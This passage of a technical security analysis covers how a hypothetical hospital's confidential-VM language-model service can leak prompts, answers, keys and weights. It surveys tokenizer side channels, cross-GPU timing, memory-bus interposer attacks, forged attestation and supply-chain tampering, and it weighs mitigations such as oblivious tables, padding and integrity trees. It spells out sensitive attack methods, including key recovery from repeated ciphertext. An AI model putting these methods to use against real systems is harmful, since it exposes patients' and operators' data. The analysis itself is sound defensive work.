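With fewer neurons, the mistakes still read naturally. One reconstruction gave "19 April 2001" for "19 April 1984", and another changed November to September. The method picks the most likely word that fits, so it tends to get details wrong when they can't be predicted from the context. In a patient record, those details would be dates and doses, so an attacker would have to treat them with some caution.

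The attack has stricter conditions than TDXRay in some respects. The attacker needs the model's weights, though not the ability to send prompts. The weights are available if the model is open, and small private adjustments to them offer little protection. Four of the five models still scored at least 0.98 after such an adjustment when the researchers monitored 200 neurons. The attack as tested fails if the hospital's model is fully proprietary, but someone who had stolen the weights could then use them to attack the prompts.

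The service also has to skip weights on the main processor. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, don't naturally produce enough zeros, so the researchers forced the weakest half of the neurons in each layer to zero. They also considered a service that keeps the busiest half of its neurons on a GPU and leaves the rest to the processor. Three models remained fully readable from the processor's half, a fourth scored 0.90, and the fifth scored 0.03.

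A service that runs every layer on the GPU avoids this leak. The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model would normally run that way for speed, so the risk mainly affects cheaper services that use fewer GPUs.

### Another program on the same machine

Several studies describe similar leaks that a much weaker attacker can exploit, and these are easy to confuse with what an operator can infer. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) assume that someone who runs a language model on a personal computer has also installed a malicious program with no special rights. The program recovers the model's answers by observing the cache while the computer turns each output number back into text.

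This attacker can't stop the victim at every page, so it waits until the victim has just run the tokenizer. It can detect this because both programs use the same copy of the tokenizer's code in memory. It then measures which parts of the innermost cache the victim has disturbed. Many tokens look alike in that cache, so the researchers trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of ambiguous signals.

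The attacks in *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Spill The Beans* (2025) also used caches to recover text, but they monitored use of the table that turns token numbers into the model's internal values. Weiss and colleagues regard the earlier attacks as less general because they depend on particular setups, such as running part of the model on the main processor.

None of this transfers directly to the hospital's cloud server. The attacker gets its timing from code it shares with the victim, but another customer's VM would normally have its own copy of the tokenizer code. The attacker also has to run on the same processor core as the victim, which simultaneous multithreading makes possible. Turning that feature off blocks this method and also removes the condition StackWarp needs. Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25 to 35% from turning it off.

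The hypervisor needs none of these arrangements, because it can pause the VM at any time and block pages without relying on multithreading. The detokenization study is still relevant to a malicious host because it confirms that the table for output text leaks too, not only the one for prompts. Hornetz and colleagues expect that their attack would extend to answers with little change, so the hospital should assume that its summaries are as exposed as its records.

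### Comparing ciphertexts on AMD

On many AMD servers, the hypervisor can also read the VM's ciphertext and, because the encryption is deterministic, tell when data returns to an earlier value. *Heracles*, which Schlüter, Wech and Shinde presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025, goes further with a chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker gets values it already knows encrypted with the victim's key, then compares the results with the ciphertext it wants to identify.

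The address in AMD's encryption formula would normally prevent this comparison, because the guess and the secret lie in different places. But a hypervisor can also have a VM's pages moved, and the processor then encrypts them again for their new location. If a guess and a secret occupy the same address *a* at different times, the host can use this rule:

E(K, *a*, guess) = E(K, *a*, secret) only if guess = secret

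The method is most useful for data with few plausible values, such as an allergy field that contains either "none" or "severe". Jo and colleagues describe work by Yan and others that combined ciphertext observation with page moves to infer part of a language model's prompt.

Intel's processors return a fixed value when the host tries to read private memory, and Hornetz and colleagues say these attacks are the reason. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding also keeps the hypervisor from comparing ciphertexts, so the software company should require it rather than assume the provider has enabled it.

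Ciphertext hiding doesn't conceal which pages the VM uses, so it wouldn't stop an attack based on access patterns. It also restricts only what software can read, so someone with physical access could still read the ciphertext on the memory bus.

### Encrypted answers on the network

Some observers can gather information without controlling the host. A model generates one token at a time, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. TLS encrypts the tokens but barely changes their length. If the summary says "no penicillin allergy" and the service sends "no", "pen", "icillin" and "allergy" separately, an observer on the network could work out that the tokens have 2, 3, 7 and 7 letters.

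Those lengths fit many phrases, so they reveal much less than table positions do, but they can still be enough to identify a topic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* study (2025) trained classifiers to recognise a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to streamed answers. Hornetz and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Nasr, who measured response times and concluded that a passive observer can learn limited information, such as the topic. For a hospital, the topic alone may be sensitive, as with HIV or pregnancy.

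The length of a prompt can also help an operator identify it. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real chatbot prompts and asked how well an observer with the whole list could identify which one a user sent. Identifying one prompt among 20,000 takes log₂(20,000) = 14.29 bits of information. Length in bytes alone provided 8.75 bits on average, which leaves about 46 candidates. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, it left about two.

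Someone who already holds a set of the hospital's leaked 16 KB records could probably tell which of them a doctor had just opened, though an observer without them can't reconstruct a record from its length.

Another customer of the same service can learn from timing too. If two prompts begin with the same text, an inference program may reuse the KV cache from the first and answer the second faster. *Spill The Beans* reports that researchers have used these timing differences to reconstruct other people's prompts. The software company can prevent this by never sharing the cache between customers. The hospital would lose little speed, because few of its records start with the same text as anyone else's prompt.

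### Timing between GPUs in one server

Cloud providers often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory and caches, but all the GPUs share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a program on one GPU repeatedly time its reads from main memory. The reads took longer when a second GPU was writing to the same memory.

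The delay depended mainly on how many different pages the second GPU touched. At the same rate of 4 GB a second, writing across a large area of memory delayed the reads by 80 nanoseconds more than writing repeatedly to a small one. The researchers attribute this to address lookups, because each GPU's traffic passes through a unit that translates addresses and has to fetch any translation it hasn't stored from main memory.

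The program could not recover any text, but it could measure how long another customer's model spent generating an answer. The researchers used these times to rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. For models that give short refusals, they could also tell refusals from other answers with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

These results depend on a victim program that writes steadily to main memory because its model doesn't fit on the GPU. The attack also failed on about a third of newly started victim programs. A production setup with vLLM, which sent its data in short bursts, didn't leak measurably.

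The study also tested two cooperating programs on separate GPUs. One deliberately created delays and the other decoded them, at 20 bits a second with almost no errors. At that rate, a malicious program could send the 32-byte key K to a neighbouring customer in about 13 seconds without using the network. Sending the weights would take almost 1,800 years, so the channel would matter most to someone who had already got malicious code into the VM and stored a copy of the encrypted weights.

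### What researchers have tested on isolated GPUs

The test systems in these studies don't include a confidential VM with an isolated GPU, so judging how far each result applies to the hospital's service requires some inference.

| Attack | Observer | Tested on | Likely effect with an isolated GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay (Hornetz and colleagues) | Host | TDX machine without a GPU | Probably the same, because the tokenizer stays on the main processor |
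| SparSEEty (Jo and colleagues) | Host | TDX machine without a GPU | Works only if the main processor runs part of the model and skips weights |
| Detokenization (Weiss and colleagues) | Unprivileged program | Laptop and desktop | The GPU makes no difference, but a program outside the VM would lack the shared code |
| Cross-GPU timing (Song and colleagues) | Customer on another GPU | Servers that separate customers by process, container or user account | Unknown |

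The last row is hard to predict. With isolation on, a GPU exchanges data with the VM through staging buffers. If the GPU reuses a small set of these buffers, it might touch too few pages to produce a clear signal, but someone would have to measure that. The network leaks are easier to judge because they arise after the answer has left both the GPU and the VM.

### Making every lookup look the same

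The direct way to fix a leaky table is to make the sequence of locations read independent of the text. A simple method is to read the whole table for every lookup, but this is slow with 128,000 entries. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) achieves the same result with fewer reads.

In one version, the VM secretly shuffles the table, so the host no longer knows that position 7 means "pen". But if "pen" came up twice, the host would still see the same position read twice. The VM therefore keeps each entry it has read in a small private store, which it searches in full at every lookup. When it needs "pen" again, it takes the entry from the store and reads an unused dummy position in the table. After a fixed number of lookups, it shuffles everything again. The host sees random positions that never repeat between shuffles, and learns only how many lookups there were.

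Lee and colleagues measured what several designs cost with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer.

| Design | Time to tokenize, relative to no protection |
|---|---|
| Shuffled table, not counting the time to reshuffle | 3.6× |
| Tree-shaped ORAM, the usual design | 19.3× |
| Shuffled table, including reshuffling | 114.1× |
| Tokenizer moved to the GPU | 631.7× |

Whether such figures are acceptable depends on the prompt's length. Hornetz and colleagues measured lookups that were 53 to 369 times slower with their oblivious table, but called the overhead acceptable because a lookup takes microseconds, far less time than the model takes to answer a short question. Lee and colleagues consider the tree design impractical for long prompts. In their tests, it roughly tripled the average time to the first token.

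In the paper's own design, OTRO, the VM keeps several copies of the tokenizer's table, each shuffled differently, and uses one while it reshuffles the others in the background. This is possible because a tokenizer never changes its table. OTRO also splits a long prompt into chunks, so the processor tokenizes the next chunk while the GPU works on the previous one.

The researchers ran OTRO in a TDX machine with an H100. With three of the four models, the first token for a 2,000-word prompt took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as without protection, but still only about 260 milliseconds. At 100,000 words, those models were 2 to 4% faster with OTRO than without protection. This comparison somewhat overstates OTRO's advantage, since a service could process prompts in overlapping chunks without any protection. With many requests at once, throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected version. The extra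 copies took up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory.

The exception was Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, where the first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even for long prompts, because the model reads prompts too quickly for the processor to reshuffle in time. The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model should be less affected, since it is much slower and gives the processor more time. With 4,000-token records, the doctor would probably wait a fraction of a second longer.

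OTRO protects the tables for input and output text. It doesn't hide the length of the prompt, the time the VM spends on it or the exact timing of instructions. Any other program in the VM that searches or sorts the record, such as a filter that looks for names, could create a new pattern for the host to observe.

### Padding, batching and dedicated machines

Padding hides lengths by rounding them up. If the client pads every record to a multiple of B bytes, a record of length ℓ appears to have this length:

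B × ⌈ℓ / B⌉

With B set to 8 KB, every record between 8 and 16 KB appears to be the same size. The padding adds negligible overhead compared with running the model, as long as the server removes it before tokenizing the record.

OTRO similarly pads its lookups with dummy ones, because their number depends on the text as well as its length. Without padding, that number narrowed the 46 or so candidates in the chatbot test to about three. Padding brought the figure back to almost 46 and added at most 92 milliseconds per request, most of which can overlap with the GPU's work.

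The service can send an answer's tokens in batches. A batch of 20 tokens reveals one combined length instead of 20 separate ones, and padding can hide that length too. Sending the whole answer at once hides still more. A doctor may accept a wait of a few seconds for a short summary, but someone chatting with a model probably wouldn't.

Using a dedicated machine stops other customers from mounting attacks that rely on a shared core or a neighbouring GPU. Putting customers' GPUs on different memory controllers, the parts of a server that manage access to main memory, is cheaper and may be enough against the GPU attack. Song and colleagues found that the signal almost disappeared when two customers' GPUs were separated this way. Neither measure protects against the provider, which still runs the hypervisor.

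### What the hospital can do about the host

No Intel TDX setting currently closes the page-blocking channel. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that Intel let customers disable page blocking for VMs that never migrate. They also propose changing how the caches label data, which would require new processors. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* argues for a feature called TDExit-Notify, which, judging by its name, would notify a VM when the host has interrupted it.

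In the meantime, the VM can monitor itself for frequent page faults and cache misses, which are signs that someone is watching. This has a fair chance of catching the setup phase of TDXRay, which made the service about ten times slower, but SparSEEty was designed to keep its overhead low to avoid detection. Attestation won't reveal either attack, because the attacker's monitoring software runs on the host and the measurement covers only the VM.

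Restarting the tokenizer every few hours would force the host to search for the table again. Restarts add little overhead, but the six-hour search came from an unoptimised prototype, and Hornetz and colleagues describe faster methods. Randomising the table's layout at each start has the same weakness, since the host can work out the new layout by sending its own prompts.

The hospital could also run the tokenizer on its own computers and exchange only encrypted token numbers with the VM. In principle, this would take both text tables out of the host's view without ORAM. The software company would have to share its vocabulary. The VM would have to avoid turning the numbers back into text for logging or filtering, and it would have to keep the next table, which Gao and colleagues attacked, on the GPU.

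How much of this is worth doing depends on whom the hospital fears. A merely curious administrator would have to modify the hypervisor and spend hours preparing, which is far more work than dumping an unprotected machine's memory. A provider acting under a government order or a skilled intruder who had taken over the host could carry out the attack. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, still lists side-channel leakage during text generation as an open problem.

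Padding, batching and separate KV caches are worth adopting even if the hospital trusts the provider, because they add little overhead and also protect against observers outside the provider. If the hospital seriously distrusts the provider, it should insist on an oblivious tokenizer or run its own tokenizer, and keep its most sensitive records off the provider's machines until one of these is in place.

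## Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Host software can reach a confidential VM's memory only through the processor, which enforces access rules. A technician who opens the server can bypass those rules by directly accessing the memory modules or the wires that connect them to the processor. Encryption is then the only protection left. It works well against someone who steals the modules, but much less well against someone who attaches a device and leaves the server running.

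### What memory encryption stops

The electrical charges that store data in main memory fade over seconds after the power fails, or over minutes if someone chills the chips first. In a cold-boot attack, a thief cuts the power, moves the cold modules to another computer and copies what is left in them. On an ordinary server, that could include the patient record, weights on their way to the GPU, and K, the key to the weights file.

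A confidential VM leaves only ciphertext in the memory modules. The processor holds the memory key and loses it when the power goes off, so nobody, including the operator, can decrypt a copy of their contents afterwards. For the same reason, a thief who pulls out a module and reads its chips in a laboratory gets only ciphertext.

Intel had such thieves in mind when it designed SGX, an older technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole VM. According to *SGX-Bomb* (2017), the original SGX encrypted memory and checked its integrity to resist cold-boot attacks, eavesdropping on the memory bus and malicious memory modules. That design protected up to 512 MB. Intel's newer server processors can encrypt 1 TB, but according to the *TEE.fail* poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel achieved this by switching to deterministic encryption and giving up protection against replayed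 data.

### Two gaps that encryption leaves

Suppose one memory cell holds a patient's allergy status, and let a two-character code stand for its ciphertext.

| Step | VM writes | Ciphertext on the wires | Ciphertext left in the cell | VM reads back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4F | 4F | none |
| 2 | severe | 91 | 91 | severe |
| 3 | none | 4F | 4F | none |
| 4 | severe, but a device discards the write | 91 | 4F | none |

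The same ciphertext appears in steps 1 and 3. If someone listening on the wires learns what 4F stands for, perhaps by getting the VM to write a value they already know, they can recognise that value from then on.

In step 4, the new status never reaches the cell. The old ciphertext decrypts without an error, and the VM reports to the doctor that the patient has no allergy. The processor doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that a value read from memory is the one last written there. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

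The wires also carry addresses, which the processor doesn't encrypt. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an eavesdropper can use these addresses to follow a program's memory accesses in detail. A request appears on the bus only when the processor's caches don't already hold the data, so the eavesdropper's view is less complete than a hypervisor's. But a device on the bus could in principle watch the same tokenizer lookups, and closing the other two gaps wouldn't prevent that.

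### Four interposers in a year

Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the equipment for tapping a memory bus cost about $170,000, which seemed to limit such attacks to well-funded laboratories. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that needed $1,000 or less. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
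|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Method | Passive: records ciphertext | Active: redirects addresses | Passive: records ciphertext | Active: discards writes |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Control of host software | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
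| Systems affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Theft of an attestation key | Access to SGX memory; forged SEV-SNP attestation | Theft of attestation keys and other private keys | Access to a TDX VM's memory; forged TDX attestation |

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* compares the two DDR4 attacks and states that neither applies directly to DDR5 or TDX. The later TEE.fail attack works against both, and Intel now lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected.

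The prices cover equipment but not expertise. The $159 reported by De Meulemeester and colleagues excludes research and assembly, but they have published their designs and code, so the next attacker can skip most of the research.

All four attacks require both physical access to the machine and control of the host's software. Someone with only one of these, such as a cleaner or a remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, couldn't carry them out alone. The likely suspects are the operator, or two people working together.

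### How repeated ciphertext gives away a private key

A passive attacker needs data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of free text can take 2^128 values, far too many to collect in a dictionary, so an attacker wouldn't simply read a patient record off the bus this way. WireTap and TEE.fail targeted private keys because signing programs look up values in small tables.

Intel's attestation keys use the ECDSA signature method. For each signature, the program picks a secret random number k and multiplies a point on a curve by it. To save time, it splits k into small groups of bits and looks up a precomputed result for each group in a table. With four bits to a group, the table has only 16 entries. The attacker learns the ciphertext of each entry, matches every lookup against those ciphertexts, and recovers k four bits at a time.

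The two halves of a signature, r and s, are public. They satisfy

s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod n

where h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to get the key:

d = r⁻¹ (s·k − h) mod n

The TEE.fail team needed only one signature. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) points out that careful programming doesn't help. Cryptographic programs often run in constant time so that their timing doesn't reveal the key, but the values they look up still produce recognisable ciphertext.

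Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which means 16 channels on DDR5. The researchers' equipment could watch only one channel, so they used their control of the host to make sure the data they wanted passed through that channel.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors and extracted private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ciphertext hiding was on, but it doesn't hide the ciphertext on the wires between the processor and memory.

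### How old data turns into control of a VM

Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same memory cell, so the attacker can save a piece of ciphertext and put it back later. Processors check for such duplicates when they start, but its interposer behaves normally until the check is over.

On AMD's machines, the researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate VM and replayed it while a malicious VM was starting. The security processor then signed a report that described the legitimate VM. Fabricked and Mior achieve the same result through firmware, but AMD could release patches for those attacks.

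DDR5 sends addresses in a different format, which makes this trick impractical. DDRop instead makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. When TDX sets up a page table for a VM, it first fills the page with empty entries. If the module discards those writes, the page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared in advance. That ciphertext decrypts into page-table entries the attacker chose, which let the attacker's own VM reach any address in the server's memory.

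De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. As in Fabricked, they corrupted another VM's encrypted settings until debugging turned on, again with a 50% chance per attempt. They then copied the VM's memory and restored its original settings, so the VM did not detect the attack. They also gave their own VM the measurement of a trusted image, and TDX issued a valid report for it.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system as well as its secrecy. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

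### A stolen key and a borrowed GPU

Each Intel server processor has a certification key, which is used to certify the attestation key that signs its reports. TEE.fail extracted the certification key from a fully updated machine. The researchers could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any report on an ordinary computer.

One of their forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. A minimum firmware version in the software company's release policy wouldn't have caught the forgery, because the key came from an up-to-date machine.

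The attack didn't break the GPU's own keys, but a GPU's report shows only that the GPU is genuine and in isolated mode, not which computer is using it. The confidential VM normally supplies that link: its measured code checks the GPU attached to it, and the VM's report shows that this code ran. Someone who can forge the VM's report can falsely claim that it did.

The researchers took a report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. They ran a notebook-hosting tool and a chat program for language models without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A fresh nonce probably wouldn't prevent this, since an attacker could forward it to the other GPU and return its answer. In the hospital's case, the software company's key service would send K to a computer that anyone can read.

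The stolen key doesn't have to come from the server the hospital uses, either. Every processor has its own key, so a theft exposes only that processor's identity. But if the key service accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, it can't tell a forged report from a real one. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key in a garage and request K from there, where the guards at the cloud provider's data centre couldn't stop them. Keysight calls this pattern "Break Once, Run Everywhere". To get patient records as well, the attacker would have to redirect the hospital's connection.

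WireTap describes a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain whose members run SGX. The attack used a forged report to join the test network and obtain a secret that members share.

Intel can revoke a stolen key only once it learns of the theft, so a theft that goes undetected leaves the key valid. TEE.fail used a bot to produce forged reports with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists to make those reports fail. Verifiers that use a list from before 9 November 2025 still accept them.

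### Memory inside the GPU package

Main memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, so an attacker can fit an interposer between a module and its socket. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has no socket. Its memory stacks sit next to the GPU chip inside the same package, joined to it by thousands of microscopic connections. An attacker would have to open the package without breaking it and then tap those connections while the GPU runs.

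None of the four attacks involved such probing. Gu and colleagues didn't try it either, and thought it would probably destroy the chip. If someone succeeded, the damage would depend on whether the GPU encrypts its HBM, and published descriptions of NVIDIA's chips conflict on this.

The links between Hopper GPUs look easier to attack, since they run outside the package and NVIDIA left them unencrypted. The four attacks didn't target those links either.

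The strength of the GPU package matters less for the hospital's service than it might seem. Someone who uses DDRop to switch on debugging can copy K from the VM's memory and decrypt the weights file at home without opening a GPU.

### Tampering before the server arrives

DDRop requires brief physical access to the server only once, after which the attacker works entirely in software. One person can therefore install the device and a stranger can use it months later. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that someone could plant an interposer, or swap in a modified memory module, while a server is in transit or a technician is setting it up. They don't report a case of this happening.

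Attestation detects a counterfeit processor, which has no certificate from AMD or Intel, but not a doctored memory module next to a genuine processor, because modules, circuit boards and cables don't sign anything. BadRAM, an attack that some of the same researchers published in 2024, exploited this gap with a modified module that reported a false size, which left the processor with two addresses for one memory location. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven stresses in its announcement of Battering RAM that the underlying hardware remains exposed.

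Tampering inside the chip factory would be worse, because a processor with altered circuits, or one whose keys somebody copied during manufacture, could sign a report that shows nothing wrong. The customer cannot independently check for this, and the Confidential Computing Consortium treats factory sabotage as out of scope.

An operator can do more about boards and modules. It can photograph them before shipping, check them against the photographs on arrival and keep a record of serial numbers, much as Apple keeps a ledger for its machines at Google. This takes labour on every server, and the inspector has to know what a normal board looks like. These checks protect the hospital only if the operator is honest.

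### The dispute over who counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It made the same point in a 2021 paper, and it declined to assign CVE identifiers to WireTap and Battering RAM. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position on TEE.fail and announces no countermeasures. SC Media reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

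The researchers reply that this leaves out the people customers fear most. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors with rack access, and authorities that compel an operator to cooperate. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

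It isn't clear how often a government would use an interposer. The Ritual essay calls it a "loud" attack, because several people have to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards, install it and keep quiet. A government could more easily send the provider a legal demand, and a US national security letter forbids the provider to tell its customer. The essay reports over 11,000 such letters in 2023. US law limits them to certain kinds of records, such as subscriber details, and they can't by themselves order a company to hand over the contents of a running VM, so the essay overstates their scope when it says that one would probably yield "everything". Other legal powers might compel more. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says it is unclear whether governments could force a cloud company to attack its own TEEs.

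The essay also speculates that Intel and AMD keep root keys for every processor they ship and that a state could demand those too. It offers no evidence that either company has received such a demand.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple, sees a more modest purpose for it. The essay quotes her as saying that it exists to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". By that standard, the price of an interposer matters less than how many employees would have to take part, because any of them could tell a newspaper.

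The vendors' position is consistent, and Intel stated it years before the attacks. But the vendors promise less than the consortium does in its paper, and their position fits badly with one of the main uses NVIDIA advertises. In a large cloud, the hospital can reasonably assume that few people could bring an interposer to the right server. If the model runs in the hospital's own server room, the hospital's IT department owns the machine, controls the host and has plenty of time. NVIDIA's reference architecture is meant for this arrangement but does not cover physical attacks, so the software company would have to rely on its contract for protection against a determined customer.

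### Repairing the encryption

A processor can store a short tag with each block of ciphertext C and check it on every read:

t = MAC(K_t, a, C)

Here K_t is a secret key inside the processor, a is the address, and MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. An attacker who changes the ciphertext, or moves it to another address, can't produce the matching tag.

Intel offers such a mode, called cryptographic integrity, on 5th generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Intel says it gives extra protection against address tricks like the one in Battering RAM. By default, TDX uses a weaker mode that relies on an ownership bit.

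Cryptographic integrity stops only part of DDRop. The attacker can no longer tamper with another customer's VM, because a different key protects it. But when the device discards a write, the old ciphertext and its tag stay in memory, and they still match. De Meulemeester and colleagues could therefore forge the measurement of their own VM in this mode too. The setting is worth requiring because it protects a running VM and the records inside it, but it wouldn't keep a key service from sending K to an impostor. A tag also wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because the same value still produces the same ciphertext.

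A counter would close both gaps. If n is the number of times the processor has written to a block, the encryption becomes

C = E(K_m, a, n, P)

where K_m is the memory key and P is the readable data. Writing the same value twice now gives two different ciphertexts, and old ciphertext fails the check because it belongs to an old n. The counters take up too much space to fit in the processor, so they have to live in the same memory that the attacker can tamper with. Designers solve this with a freshness tree. Each group of counters gets a counter and tag of its own, those groups form larger groups, and so on up to a single root that stays inside the processor.

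A simple design stores an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block. These alone take up a quarter as much space as the data, or 256 GB for 1 TB. If each group has eight members, a tree over 512 MB needs 8 levels and a tree over 1 TB needs 12, and a read might have to check all of them. Real designs can pack counters more tightly and cache the busiest parts of the tree, so these figures are closer to an upper estimate. The overhead still helps explain why Intel gave up replay protection when it expanded the encrypted memory.

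A chip maker could perhaps protect only the most sensitive structures this way. The page tables for 1 TB of memory take about 2 GB, at 8 bytes per 4 KB page. Such a design might have prevented the DDRop attack on TDX, but an attacker could still replay patient records stored outside the protected part.

None of this can be added to servers already in use. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption engine through an update, so customers would have to wait for new processors.

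### Detecting an interposer

The older devices had to slow the memory down, so an operator that monitors memory speed across its servers might notice them. WireTap ran the memory at 1,333 million transfers a second, and the DDR5 equipment used for TEE.fail also needed a reduced speed. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed, so monitoring memory speed would not reveal it.

Someone can also open the server and look for the device. Removing a memory module normally requires switching the machine off, which destroys the VM and its copy of K. An attacker therefore has to install the device before the next VM starts, so an unexplained outage is a reason to inspect the server before sending it any keys. But servers go down for many innocent reasons, and the operator is the one who reports the outages.

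### Knowing where the server is

Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told an interviewer, "We don't know where the hardware is," according to an account on Wombatech. The firmware that Google Cloud publishes for its confidential VMs would produce the same TDX report on a server at home as in Google's data centre, according to the Ritual essay.

A simple remedy is a list of approved processors. The software company can extend its earlier release policy:

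release K only if M is approved, debugging is off, v ≥ v_min(p), and c ∈ A

Here c identifies the individual processor and A is the set of processors that the company believes are in a safe place. A key from a second-hand server no longer helps an attacker, because that server isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. A list suits a hospital model that runs on a few known servers. It is harder to keep current in a large cloud, where a VM may restart on any of thousands of machines.

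Signed statements from the operator scale better. Intel has published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls. Resetting the processor creates a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, which helps after a suspected theft. When the Ritual essay appeared, Intel hadn't yet released the tools, and AMD had announced nothing comparable. Microsoft's Azure already added its own signature to attestation, but this put Microsoft's software between the customer and the hardware report. Google offered a signed statement for its managed container service but not for ordinary confidential VMs.

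Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm that a processor is in a particular provider's possession. This works even if the provider won't sign anything, but someone has to check every processor. The project's public register also wasn't yet searchable.

According to the essay, every TEE-based blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards. None continued to accept newcomers based on an attestation report alone.

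Proof of location lets the hospital check whose building the server is in, but it doesn't protect against the building's owner. Using several providers doesn't solve this either. If two providers summarised the same record, a doctor might notice that one had altered its summary, but insiders at both providers could try to read the record.

### Guards, sealed racks and two-person access

The essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and says that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An attacker who gets past these measures needs only a short time with the server. According to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes and WireTap takes under 45. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install.

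A sealed rack helps mainly by showing that someone has opened it. If the seal has a serial number and someone outside the maintenance team checks it, a technician can't open the server and close it again unnoticed. A two-person rule protects against a single bribed employee only if the second person stays for the whole visit and understands the work well enough to recognise an unfamiliar board between a module and its socket. Both measures are cheap compared with new processors, and an operator can introduce them now.

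They also depend on who holds the keys to the rack. If the cloud provider appoints both technicians, the rule protects the hospital from a rogue employee but not from the provider's management or a court order. In the hospital's own server room, the software company could insist that one of the two technicians work for it or for an auditor it chooses. The hospital would then have to wait for that person whenever a memory module failed.

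## Malicious code that enters before the software is measured

An attacker can get malicious code into the hospital's confidential VM by altering the software before anyone measures it, without touching the server or its firmware. The processor then protects that code along with everything else in the VM, and the attestation report is still accurate.

### From source code to measurement

The software company writes only a small part of what runs in its VM. The rest might include an open-source inference program, a few hundred libraries, the GPU drivers and a Linux system. A build server collects these parts and uses a compiler to turn source code into machine code. It packs the result into a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs. It then builds the container image into the VM image. The company signs the VM image, computes its measurement M and adds M to the key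 service's list.

| Stage | Who could alter it | Would attestation reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own code | Its developers, or someone with a stolen developer account | No |
| Libraries | Their maintainers, or someone with a maintainer's credentials | No |
| Compiler and other build tools | The tools' suppliers, or someone who can tamper with the download | No |
| Build server and unapproved image | The company's build engineers, or an intruder | No |
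| Signing | Whoever controls the signing key or the release pipeline | No, because a valid signature doesn't make an image harmless |
| Approved image in storage or on the host | The cloud provider, or anyone who can write to the storage | Yes, because M changes |
| Files that the VM loads after measurement | Whoever supplies them | Only if the measured code checks them |

Attestation checks whether the measurement of the loaded image matches the approved measurement (M_loaded = M_approved). It detects changes made to the image after approval because they alter only M_loaded, but it does not detect changes made before approval because they alter both measurements.

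Build tools are easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about a build setup for Intel's SGX that downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have added malware to those tools.

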